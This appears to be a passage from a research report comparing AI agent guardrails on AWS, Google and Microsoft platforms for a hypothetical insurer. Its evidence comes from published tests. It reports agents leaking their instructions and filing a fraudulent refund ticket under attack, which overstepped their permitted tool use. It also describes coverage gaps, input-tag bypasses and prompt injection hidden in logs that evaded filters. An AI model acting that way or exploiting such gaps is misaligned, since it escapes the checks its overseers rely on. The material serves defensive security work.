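The four most important omissions are MCP servers, code execution, custom functions and calls to other agents. The pseudonymous engineer 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) checked the official documentation as of 3 August 2026 and also concluded, in *Day 22｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, that nobody should assume Foundry scans MCP servers or custom Python functions.

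How the insurer connects a tool can therefore matter as much as the guardrail it writes. Foundry can scan both the query and the results when the records agent searches claim files through Azure AI Search, but not when the agent reaches the same files through an MCP server. The tool-call check would apply to the payments agent's refund program if the insurer offered it as an Azure Function or an OpenAPI tool. Microsoft also has a gateway that MCP tool traffic can pass through.

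Calls between agents are harder to fix. Suppose the intake agent calls the research agent with the Agent2Agent tool, and the research agent's summary still contains a hidden instruction from a web page. The intake agent receives the summary as a tool response, but the Agent2Agent tool is not on the list, so an indirect-attack control on the intake agent would not examine it. The research agent's own guardrail should still check the request it receives and the reply it gives, but the insurer then depends entirely on the research agent's settings. The best place to catch the instruction is in the research agent's tool response, when the page first arrives through Bing.

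大魔術熊貓工程師 proposes refusing any tool call that the checks cannot cover. The engineer wrote a small program in which an authorisation rule first decides whether a user may perform an action. The content and injection checks can then block an action that the rule allowed, but they cannot override a refusal. In a test of six invented cases, the program refused two harmlessly worded requests for lack of permission, one for its content, one for signs of an attack, and one because it used an MCP tool outside the covered set. It allowed only an employee's query about her own expenses. The detector results were preset, so the exercise tests the order of decisions, not how well Microsoft's classifiers work. This policy would rule out all MCP servers and calls between agents for the insurer, which may not be able to do without them.

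Hosted agents have another safeguard, which does not depend on reading text. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a policy that a developer attaches to a hosted agent to control which outside addresses it can reach. In Audit mode the developer observes the agent's connections, and in Enforced mode the policy allows some destinations and denies others. A hidden instruction to send a claimant's data to a stranger's server would fail if the server was not an allowed destination. A search query containing the same data would still go through, because the research agent needs to reach its search engine.

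Another limit in June 2026 was that agent guardrails applied only to agents built in Foundry Agent Service, not to agents that a company ran elsewhere and only registered with Foundry. That may be changing. In November Microsoft described the engine underneath its guardrails as working across frameworks and clouds, and as using fixed rules and judgements by language models as well as classifiers.

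### What was still in preview

According to 大魔術熊貓工程師, guardrails for models were generally available on 3 August 2026, but guardrails for agents and the tool-call and tool-response checkpoints were still in preview. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), a summary of the releases from Microsoft's Ignite conference on 24 November, lists guardrails with custom rules as a private preview and does not list agent guardrails among the features that had become generally available. Personal-data detection, task adherence and the guided set-up were also in preview in June, and Microsoft did not recommend the guided set-up for production work.

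Some related features have moved faster than the guardrails. Brady reports that the network controls for hosted agents and the Agent2Agent tool were generally available by November. A company can therefore connect its agents with a generally available tool, but the guardrails on those agents may still be in preview and, on the latest evidence, cannot scan calls between agents as tool traffic.

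## Spring 2026: company-wide baselines and how they combine with an agent's own settings

On Microsoft's platform, giving an agent its own guardrail can remove a check that the security team put on the shared model. On Amazon's, an inline agent can run with no guardrail if a programmer leaves one field out of the call. If the insurer's four agents became forty, written by several teams, at least one would probably have a weak profile. One weak profile can put other agents at risk, because a hidden instruction that gets past the research agent can reach the payments agent through the intake agent's request.

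The usual remedy is a baseline, a set of guardrail settings that an account, project or organisation imposes on many agents. Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings* (2025) says the purpose is to prevent individual developers from lowering security standards, by accident or on purpose. But a baseline will sometimes conflict with an agent's own guardrail, and each of the three companies handles this differently.

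### March 2025: AWS refuses calls that lack a guardrail

AWS's first baseline used its access-control system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls what each user or program may do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a condition that an administrator can add to the permission to call a model. With this condition, Bedrock rejects any request that doesn't name a particular guardrail.

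The administrator writes one rule allowing model calls that name the guardrail and another denying calls that do not. The denial overrides the caller's other permissions, so even a developer with broad access cannot bypass it. The rules can accept one numbered version of a guardrail, any version, or a list of several guardrails.

たかくに (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock のモデル実行に Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の利用を強制する IAM 条件キーが登場しました*, tested the condition two days after its release. The engineer, from the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, created a guardrail with one blocked word and asked a model why the sky is blue. Bedrock refused calls that specified no guardrail and answered when the call specified the right one. When the question also contained the blocked word, Bedrock returned the guardrail's refusal message.

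The condition only checks the request and does not add a missing guardrail, so every program has to name the guardrail in its requests. Older programs that don't will stop working when the rule takes effect. The request also has only one field for a guardrail, so a call that names the company's guardrail cannot also name the agent's own. The insurer could put all four agents' guardrails on the accepted list, but the rule would then ensure only that each call used one of the four.

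AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) lists three limits. The first was that a guardrail could not be shared across AWS accounts, the separate containers for a company's systems and permissions, so a company needed a copy in each account.

The second limit concerned agents. When an application runs a Bedrock agent through the InvokeAgent call, Bedrock makes several model calls on the application's behalf. Only some of those calls include the required guardrail, so the condition makes the agent fail with an access error. AWS advised customers to use one access role, a set of permissions that a program takes on, for direct model calls and a different one for agents. In practice, that exempted agents from the rule. The insurer could use this method to require a guardrail on a programmer's direct model calls, but not on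 its claims-desk agent.

The error can be hard to diagnose. In *Access Denied*, a question on AWS's forum, a developer describes an agent that works only when its guardrail is detached. The reply lists the InvokeAgent limit first among several possible causes. But the access policy in the question doesn't include the condition, so a missing permission seems at least as likely.

This limit matters less on AgentCore, where a guardrail applies to the model call, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. An agent whose own code calls the model can specify the required guardrail in every call.

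### Text that the caller leaves unchecked

The third limit was that callers could decide which parts of a prompt the guardrail would check. They do this by placing markers, called input tags, around text. Checking less text is faster and cheaper. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that a prompt may contain the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documents, and the user's question, and only the question may need checking. In a long conversation, the guardrail may already have checked the earlier messages.

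When a prompt contains tags, the guardrail checks only the text inside them. A user with permission to call a model could therefore satisfy the March 2025 condition by naming the right guardrail and still leave part of the prompt unchecked. The guardrail would still check the model's entire response.

An honest mistake has the same effect. If the developer of the insurer's research agent tagged only the question and treated search results as trusted, the guardrail would skip the web pages, where hidden instructions are most likely to be. AWS also recommends adding a new random suffix to the tags in every request, because an attacker who can predict the tag may be able to place text outside the part the guardrail checks.

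When a prompt has no tags, the guardrail checks all of it with every filter except the one for prompt attacks, which needs tags. A developer who turns that filter on but never tags anything may have no detection of prompt injection, even though the guardrail's settings show the filter as active.

### April 2026: AWS adds the guardrail itself

AWS was still previewing a second kind of baseline in January 2026 and made it generally available on 3 April (*AWS's Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards (2026)*). Bedrock now adds the company's guardrail to each model call, so the calling program does not have to specify it.

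An administrator can impose a guardrail at the organisation or account level. At the organisation level, the company creates the guardrail in its management account, which controls all its other accounts, and refers to it in a policy. The administrator can attach that policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. At the account level, an administrator chooses a guardrail for every model call from that account. Both levels require a numbered version of the guardrail, which the accounts under the policy cannot edit. Both also work region by region, so a company needs the guardrail in every AWS region where it runs models.

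The guardrail named in the request is a third level. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), all three guardrails run, and where they contain the same control, the most restrictive version takes precedence. An agent's own guardrail can therefore add to the company's restrictions but cannot relax them.

A company might attach one organisation-level policy to the whole organisation and another to its claims department. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* states that inheritance rules combine such policies into one effective policy for each account. An administrator should therefore check the claims account's effective policy before assuming that both guardrails run there.

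AWS charges for each enforced guardrail according to its safeguards, so a company pays again when the same check runs at another level. The checks also count towards the usage limits of the account that made the call, so a busy claims desk could reach its limit because of a guardrail its own developers did not choose.

The release extends coverage to "all model invocations" with Bedrock, but AWS's instructions for testing it list only four types of call. AWS's *Monitor the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a second address for Bedrock models that accepts requests in formats designed by OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the four calls uses those formats. A company whose agents use the second address can test whether the baseline applies there by sending a forbidden phrase through it.

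### Tags, exclusions and wrong references

The new baseline let the administrator overrule the caller's tags. In the preview, the administrator had to choose whether to honour or ignore them, and AWS recommended ignoring them to prevent bypasses. However, the sample policy directly below that advice was set to honour them, so anyone who copied it would still have allowed bypasses.

AWS has since replaced this setting with a finer one. According to its *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, the administrator chooses "comprehensive" or "selective" checking separately for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and for the messages in the conversation.

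| Setting | If the caller tags some text | If the caller tags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Checks everything | Checks everything |
| Selective, for messages | Checks the tagged text | Checks everything |
| Selective, for the system prompt | Checks the tagged text | Checks nothing |

Comprehensive checking is the default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls it the safer choice when a company does not want to rely on callers to tag content correctly, and suggests selective checking when the company trusts callers and wants to reduce processing.

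The bottom right cell of the table needs the most attention because AWS's current sample policy uses selective checking for the system prompt. That is reasonable if developers write all of it, but some programs insert retrieved documents or customer details. With selective checking and no tags, the baseline would skip that inserted text. The insurer should also test whether comprehensive checking runs the prompt-attack filter on untagged messages, because the policy documentation does not mention that filter.

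Administrators can list models to include in the baseline or exclude from it. A model on both lists is excluded. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, need to be excluded because guardrails do not support them. In the preview, calling one under an enforced guardrail returned an error. If the records agent used an embedding model to search claim files, a baseline without this exclusion would break its search. AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models.

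Excluding a model that writes text is riskier, because the exclusion applies to every agent under the policy that uses the model. If the insurer excluded one to suit the records agent, any other agent under that policy would lose the baseline if it switched to that model. Listing the included models has a similar weakness, because a newly released model is not on the list. Including all models and excluding a few by name avoids that gap.

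Enforced guardrails also cannot contain automated reasoning checks, which test an answer against a set of logical rules. An insurer that uses these checks on statements about policy terms would have to keep them in an individual agent's guardrail.

The most disruptive mistake is to put the wrong guardrail identifier in a policy. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that this will make all Bedrock calls fail across the part of the organisation that the policy covers. No unchecked text reaches a model, but one typing error could stop the claims desk and everything else the company runs on Bedrock. AWS therefore advises attaching a policy to a few accounts first and making sure they have permission to use the guardrail.

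People inside an account may also be able to remove its account-level baseline. Turbot's *aws-prevention v5.4.0* (2026), a release note from a cloud-compliance software vendor, describes a new check for organisation-wide rules that forbid accounts from changing or deleting their enforced guardrail. A company that relies on account-level baselines should have such a rule to keep teams from switching off a guardrail they find inconvenient.

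### Google's templates and floors

Google's equivalent of a guardrail is a Model Armor template, which lists the filters to run and the confidence level that triggers each one. A program can use one template for a prompt and another for the response, so the insurer could give each of its agents a different pair.

Google Cloud's baseline is a floor setting. An administrator can set a floor at any level of the customer's hierarchy, which runs from the organisation down through folders to projects. The floor stops developers from creating or updating a template that is less strict than it is. It can also screen calls to Gemini models directly, even when a program names no template.

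Google's 2025 page stated that when floors conflict, the lower level prevails, and Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* gave the same rule in August 2026. The 2025 page gives the example of a folder whose floor requires a filter for malicious web addresses and a project in that folder whose floor requires detection of prompt injection. Templates in the project must include the injection filter but do not need the web-address filter. The project's floor replaces the folder's entirely, even though a template could easily meet both.

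An organisation's floor is therefore only a default, which a project can inherit, replace with its own or disable. If the insurer's security team required injection detection throughout the company, an administrator of the research project could remove the requirement there. Changing a floor requires a specific permission, so the insurer can protect its baseline by withholding that permission from project teams.

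At run time a different rule applies. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that a template named in a request overrides the floor for that request. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because a developer could not have saved the template if it was weaker than the floor. But there are gaps:

- A template created before the floor can be weaker. Google's 2025 page describes a high-severity alert for such templates, for customers on the two upper tiers of its Security Command Center.
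- The check on new templates does not cover personal-data settings. A floor that requires personal-data detection does not guarantee that every template has it.
- A template can log violations without blocking them. Google's sample alert compares filters and confidence levels but not this mode, so the insurer should test whether a log-only template can override a floor that blocks.

The floor also starts in log-only mode when an administrator connects it to Gemini through Google's command-line tool, and it blocks nothing until the administrator changes the mode. Each project has to turn on this screening separately.

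Gemini also has its own safety filters. If a request sets those filters and the project has a floor, both run and the most restrictive outcome applies, which is similar to AWS's rule. A request that sets the filters and also specifies a template returns an error.

When Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or does not operate in the region that handles the request, the platform continues without screening, whereas AWS's mistyped reference stops everything. During a short outage, the insurer would probably accept unscreened text in an agent that summarises weather reports. It should want the payments agent's call to fail, so that agent needs another control that does not depend on Model Armor. The connection to Gemini also does not screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, and garage invoices often arrive as PDFs.

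### Microsoft looks for weak guardrails

Microsoft's baseline is a guardrail policy, which it describes as a minimum set of controls for model deployments. An administrator can apply the policy to a whole subscription (Azure's unit for billing and permissions) or to one group of resources in it, and can exempt particular deployments or groups. Microsoft suggests exemptions for test environments and for older deployments that cannot meet the new requirements.

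Azure Policy, Microsoft's general service for checking cloud resources against company rules, then scans the deployments. The Foundry portal labels noncompliant deployments "Violations detected" and shows each one's settings beside the requirements. Users with access can click "Fix now" to open the settings for editing. A new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the portal, and results appear only after the scan.

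These steps detect and repair weak guardrails. Microsoft's instructions do not describe blocking the creation of a weak deployment or adding the missing control while the deployment is in use. A weak deployment keeps running with its existing filter until somebody fixes it. The insurer could check whether its policy also blocks noncompliant deployments by trying to create one in a test subscription.

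The policy also covers model deployments, but an agent with its own guardrail no longer uses the deployment's guardrail. The research agent could therefore run on a deployment that passes every check while its own guardrail lacks most controls. Microsoft's dashboard for agents should show this gap, but someone still has to fix it.

### A strict company and a loose research agent

Suppose the insurer wants its hate filter to act on anything rated low or above. The research agent's developer has set that agent's filter to act only on content rated high, because it kept blocking useful pages over reader comments under local storm reports. The agent now opens a page that the filter rates medium. The rating measures confidence on AWS and Google, and severity on Microsoft. The table assumes that the filter receives the page on all three platforms and that Google's screening is in blocking mode.

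| Platform and situation | Setting enforced | Result for the page |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, company guardrail covers the agent's model | Company's and agent's; the stricter decides | Blocked |
| AWS, company policy excludes the agent's model | Agent's | Allowed |
| Google, floor set before the developer writes a template | Company's, because Google rejects the loose template | Blocked |
| Google, loose template older than the floor | Agent's template | Allowed; some customers get an alert |
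| Google, project has its own looser floor | Agent's template, which meets the project's floor | Allowed |
| Microsoft, agent has its own guardrail | Agent's | Allowed; the deployment still passes its scan |
| Microsoft, agent has no guardrail and its deployment complies | Company's, through the deployment | Blocked |

AWS's rule protects the baseline best. The only way around it in the table is an exclusion, which an administrator has to write deliberately. On Google's platform, the result depends on whether the floor or the template came first, and on who can edit the project's settings. On Microsoft's platform, the company can have a compliant deployment and a non-compliant agent at the same time.

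On all three platforms, an agent's settings can be stricter than the company's. If the insurer set a lenient company-wide filter and the research agent's developer chose a strict one, all three platforms would block the page.

### How much to decide centrally

The main argument for central control is that it covers agents that would otherwise be missed. A baseline that the platform adds to every call applies even if a developer forgot the guardrail, an experiment became a product without anyone noticing, or a new team opened an account last week. Reviewing agents individually would not reliably find all of these cases in time. The security team can also change a setting once instead of asking forty developers to change it.

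The drawback is that a central setting has to suit every agent it covers. If the insurer lowered the injection detector's threshold company-wide to suit the research agent, 55 more legitimate messages a day could fail at intake, based on the invented figures from earlier. A company-wide block on personal data would be worse, because under AWS's rule the records agent's own guardrail could not lift it.

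Mandatory guardrails also miss some harmful content. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of it, so by the company's own figure at least 12% gets through.

Local exceptions let the people who know an agent's job adjust its checks. They can see that a records agent needs names and diagnoses, or that a filter blocks every second page about hail. But exceptions tend to stay in place after the reason for them is gone. They can also affect other agents, as when text that a lenient research agent lets through becomes part of the intake agent's history. An exception may also cover more than it needs to. An AWS administrator who wants to exempt the records agent has to exclude its model or move the agent to a separate account with a different policy. Excluding the model also exempts other agents that use it. A separate account avoids this but takes more work.

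The three rules call for different baselines. On AWS, nobody can loosen the company-wide guardrail at a lower level, so it should contain only what every covered agent can work with, such as a moderate hate filter. Personal-data rules are better left to individual agents or separate accounts. On Google's and Microsoft's platforms, the company can start with a stricter baseline because a project or an agent can depart from it. Someone then needs to read the list of departures regularly, and on Microsoft's platform that list must include the agents' own guardrails as well as the deployments.

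## What tests of agent teams in 2025 and 2026 found

A guardrail on a team of agents can fail in three ways. The check may never run on the text that matters, as when an agent uses a tool that Foundry cannot scan. It may run and miss the problem. Or the harm may come only from several messages together, so that no check on a single message could find it. The insurer needs to know which of these happened before it changes a setting:

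| Failure | What the log shows | Would a stricter threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| The check did not run | No result for that text | No |
| The check ran and missed | A result that allowed the text | Sometimes, with more false alarms |
| No single check could find the problem | A result for every message, all of them allowed | Only by blocking ordinary answers too |

Tests from 2025 and 2026 include examples of all three. Most of the tests used research prototypes or detectors that anyone can download, and only a few measured the cloud companies' own filters.

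### An unprotected team on Bedrock

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published in April 2026, reports attacks on a complete team of Bedrock agents. Unit 42 is the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems.

The researchers used a sample application from an AWS workshop. Its supervisor agent delegated work to three collaborators, which forecast energy consumption, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. All four agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with AWS's default prompts. The researchers did not enable the guardrails or Bedrock's pre-processing, which vets a user's message before the agents start work. They acted as an ordinary user with access to the chat window and attacked the team in both of Bedrock's delegation modes.

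The solar agent paraphrased its instructions in enough detail to reveal its role, abilities and rules. The agent for peak demand described each of its tools, including the inputs they required. The researchers then got the solar agent to open a fraudulent support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits for the attacker. That agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar problems it could not resolve, but according to the log, the tool ran with exactly the attacker's text. The test ended there, so it does not show whether anyone would have paid.

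These attacks succeeded when no check was running. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. When the researchers turned on Bedrock's prompt-attack guardrail, as AWS had suggested, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated.

This result is a good reason to switch the guardrail on, but weak evidence of how well it resists a determined attacker. Unit 42's researchers developed their attacks against an unprotected application and do not report reworking them once the guardrail was active. All the attacks came through the chat window, so the test did not cover instructions hidden in a web page. Unit 42 also does not report how strict the filter was, or whether it was on the supervisor, the collaborators or all four agents.

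Unit 42 recommends varying guardrails by role, with more emphasis on protecting privacy for an agent that processes data and on preventing injection attacks for one that writes code. Its researchers did not test a team whose agents had different guardrails.

### Private data in messages between agents

The insurer's intake agent could send the research agent a customer's whole claim when a postcode and a date would do. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents overshare like this. Its 1,000 scenarios were split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, but the task needed only three. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in a message, shared memory or the final answer.

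The study ran every scenario on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. It kept 4,979 complete runs, each of which included a single-agent version and a version in which a coordinator delegated to a worker.

| Where private data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
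| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Anywhere in the above | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work between agents made private data less likely to appear in answers to users but spread it more widely inside the system. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private data passed between the agents but did not appear in the final answer. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check on final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Of the runs that leaked private data anywhere, about 61% had none in the final answer.

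El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict data minimisation rule, under which an agent should receive only what its task requires, so a leak in their sense does not necessarily mean that an outsider read the data. Oversharing still makes a breach easier. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

The 68.8% figure can't be used to predict results for other systems, because the rate for messages between agents ranged from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large. In separate tests of four popular agent frameworks without an attacker, the rate was 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but its breakdown shows a rate of 69.3% in the main runs that had no attacker. The choice of scenarios probably explains more of the difference.

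The researchers also tried several defences on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks. Filtering the final answer cut its leak rate from 48% to 1%, but leaks on the internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter didn't check those channels. The insurer takes the same risk if it checks only the intake agent's replies for personal data.

Moving the check inside the team worked much better. In a trial of 120 scenarios, a prototype that redacted messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the redacted data.

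Unlike an ordinary personal-data filter, the prototype had a list of the fields each channel was allowed to carry. An ordinary filter has no way to determine whether the receiving agent needs a diagnosis, and it may not recognise the diagnosis at all. About 82% of the leaks the researchers found were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnostic code. In a test on 1,000 pieces of text, methods that matched patterns and named items found only 18% of the leaks, so a company that relied on them would miss most leaks even with the check in the right place.

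### Attacks hidden in tool output

Injection detectors have a similar weakness, because the text around an attack can hide it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs, where programs record events and errors. An outsider can often get text into a log by causing an error, because the error message tends to repeat what the user typed. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls and placed them in realistic logs and reports.

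Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected only the most obvious of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Both detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log text, so the checks had run but missed the attacks inside the logs. Shah lists Bedrock's guardrail as not inspecting tool results, so its check did not run. A developer on Bedrock could still send a tool's output through ApplyGuardrail, AWS's stand-alone text check.

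The trial was small, and one person wrote all the attacks. But if Model Armor caught even one in nine attacks of this sort, the chance of it missing 32 in a row would be under 3%. The result may not carry over to other material, such as web pages or claim files. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that its vulnerability rewards do not cover ways around safety guardrails.

When the content filters missed an attack, the outcome depended on the model and its instructions. Shah gave eight models tools for running commands, intercepted every command before it could take effect, and repeated each attack five times. When the agent's job was to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When the instructions told the agent to report its findings and fix nothing, Llama's rate fell to 30%, and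 every other model's was below 2%. In this test, narrowing the agent's job was far more effective than the content filters.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors on tool output at a larger scale, using fifteen that anyone can download and none of the cloud companies' own. Liu took the test tasks from two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has tasks such as banking and travel booking, and τ-bench, which has customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model and recorded what the tools returned. These outputs contained no planted attacks, so every alarm on them was false. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled any output that differed from the clean one as attacked.

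The table shows five of the detectors. The false alarm figures use each detector's standard threshold. For each of the last three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that column's benchmark. The last column is for BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
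|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

One false alarm is enough to stop an agent's task, so false alarms can stop a much larger share of tasks than the share of tool outputs they flag. Tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark involve three or four tool outputs on average. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged fewer than a third of the clean outputs but would have stopped more than two thirds of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, rated a message confirming a password update as almost certainly an attack.

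A team choosing a detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Liu attributes this to PIGuard's training, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. PIGuard's developers also trained it on most of the attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than attacks it had not been trained on. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs and on no data from any of the three benchmarks. This fits Shah's finding that filters detected an attack presented alone but not inside a log.

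Attackers who rework their text against a particular detector would get past it more often, so Liu treats these detection rates as upper bounds.

### False alarms and unnoticed misses

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is an older comparison of how three major cloud platforms, which it does not name, filter what users type. It covers the platforms as they stood before 10 March 2025. The researchers used the same model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. They then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research.

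| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreak prompts blocked at input | Replies to jailbreak prompts blocked at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 2 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 1 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) | 0 |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. At the same false-alarm rates, Platform 2 would block about six of the insurer's 980 legitimate messages a day and Platform 3 about 128. The insurer's rates may differ, because the harmless prompts in the test were about subjects like mathematics, code and photography. Mathematics questions made up 95 of Platform 3's false alarms, and all three platforms blocked at least one harmless request to review code.

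The output filters caught very little, partly because the model refused many of the harmful requests, which left no harmful output to block in those cases. The test therefore provides little evidence of how an output filter would perform with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

The insurer would find it hard to produce such a table for its own traffic, because customers may complain about wrongly blocked messages but nobody reports an attack that went unnoticed. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out that privacy rules often prevent staff from reading live messages, so operators can see what a guardrail decided but not whether it was right. The three work at Microsoft but did not test its filters. They ran three guardrail models with published weights on 13 public datasets, covering areas including harmful content, jailbreaks and injection. On average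 the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of the texts they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others.

Faulkner and colleagues then tested whether a second model could find the errors without a person reading the messages. For the weakest guardrail, assuming that every decision was correct would be right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten worked examples from other datasets, judged the decisions correctly 84% of the time. For companies that do not allow even a model to read the text, they tried a simpler model that used scrambled fingerprints of each message. It improved on assuming that every decision was correct by at most three percentage points. An insurer with rules that strict would have to rely on its own test messages.

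### Other languages and long texts

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a filter's performance can vary between languages. The team, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, collected 1,341 texts in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and translated each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. About 77% of the texts were harmful.

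Researchers scored 13 filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Google's Model Armor averaged 69.5 across Singlish, Malay, Chinese and Tamil, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety averaged 66.2. Bedrock's guardrail scored 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. A filter that caught three of the roughly 1,030 harmful texts and raised no false alarms would score 0.6.

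Chua and colleagues used default settings and do not say which tier of Bedrock's filters they tested, so the lowest scores may come from a configuration that did not support those languages. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Amazon and Microsoft, because some of the texts came from a search for mistakes that five filters had made, including theirs but not Google's.

The filters also raised false alarms on local idioms. Singlish speakers may express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks, and most of the filters flagged this as a serious risk of self-harm. A filter at intake could block a claimant who wrote that way about a slow refund.

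*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a later test set for Southeast Asian languages, criticises the Singapore data for reflecting how people talk to each other on forums rather than how they address a model. Chua and colleagues had rewritten part of the material as instructions to a model, which partly answers this criticism. They also left out jailbreaks, which is a larger gap for the insurer. Their scores cover harmful content, so the results don't show how well an injection detector works in Malay.

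None of these studies tested how detection changes with the length of a text. Liu's detectors take between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so longer texts must be split. A claim file can be many times that length. Since a few lines of log text were enough to hide Shah's attacks, the insurer should test its detectors on complete files, with the planted instruction in different places.

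### Harmless answers that add up to a secret

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies teams in which each agent holds one table of data. In its example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another matches the numbers to purchases, and a third holds information from insurance claims. A questioner learns from the first two that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, while the third shows no diagnosed heart condition. Together, the answers suggest that John is worried about his heart and is checking it himself. Better detection would not solve this problem, because each table is harmless on its own.

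No table contains that conclusion, so no agent discloses it. The paper defines the secret as *s\** = *g*(*S*), where *S* is everything the questioner knows, including background knowledge and all the answers so far, and *g* is the reasoning that combines them. A guardrail on one agent checks a single answer, so the questioner can still work out *s\** even if every guardrail correctly allows its own agent's answer. A stricter threshold does not solve this, because the same purchase record might be needed to answer an ordinary question about a return.

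A check on the final output helps only if an agent states the conclusion. If someone asked the insurer's intake agent the three questions on three different days and combined the answers themselves, the conclusion would not appear in any text the insurer could check.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios, balanced between combinations that exposed something private and combinations that answered a legitimate question. They used the model Qwen3-32B as the attacker and gave it a correct plan for questioning the agents. A real attacker would have to work out that plan, so the results are close to an upper bound on leakage. They compared ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of private combinations that the attacker failed to work out, and the second is the share of legitimate ones that succeeded.

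| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about the request | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also use a list of sensitive combinations and the agent's own past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimate what the questioner already knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Share histories and vote, with one objection enough to block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

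With only the list and its own history, GPT-5 blocked most of the private combinations, while the other two models blocked well under half. When agents estimated the questioner's aims, all three models blocked more, but they also refused more legitimate requests. When agents shared their histories and voted, they blocked slightly less and answered more of the legitimate requests.

The defenders in this experiment were language models reasoning about each request, not content filters like those on the cloud platforms. A filter such as Model Armor checks each text without the earlier conversation, so it has no equivalent of a shared history. A voting scheme would also need every agent to share its record of questions and answers with the others, and the insurer might not want its records agent to do that.

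### One guardrail for all, or one for each role

None of these experiments compared a shared guardrail with separate guardrails for each role on the same team. The case for separate guardrails therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that agents with different data and tools face different risks, with some indirect support from the tests.

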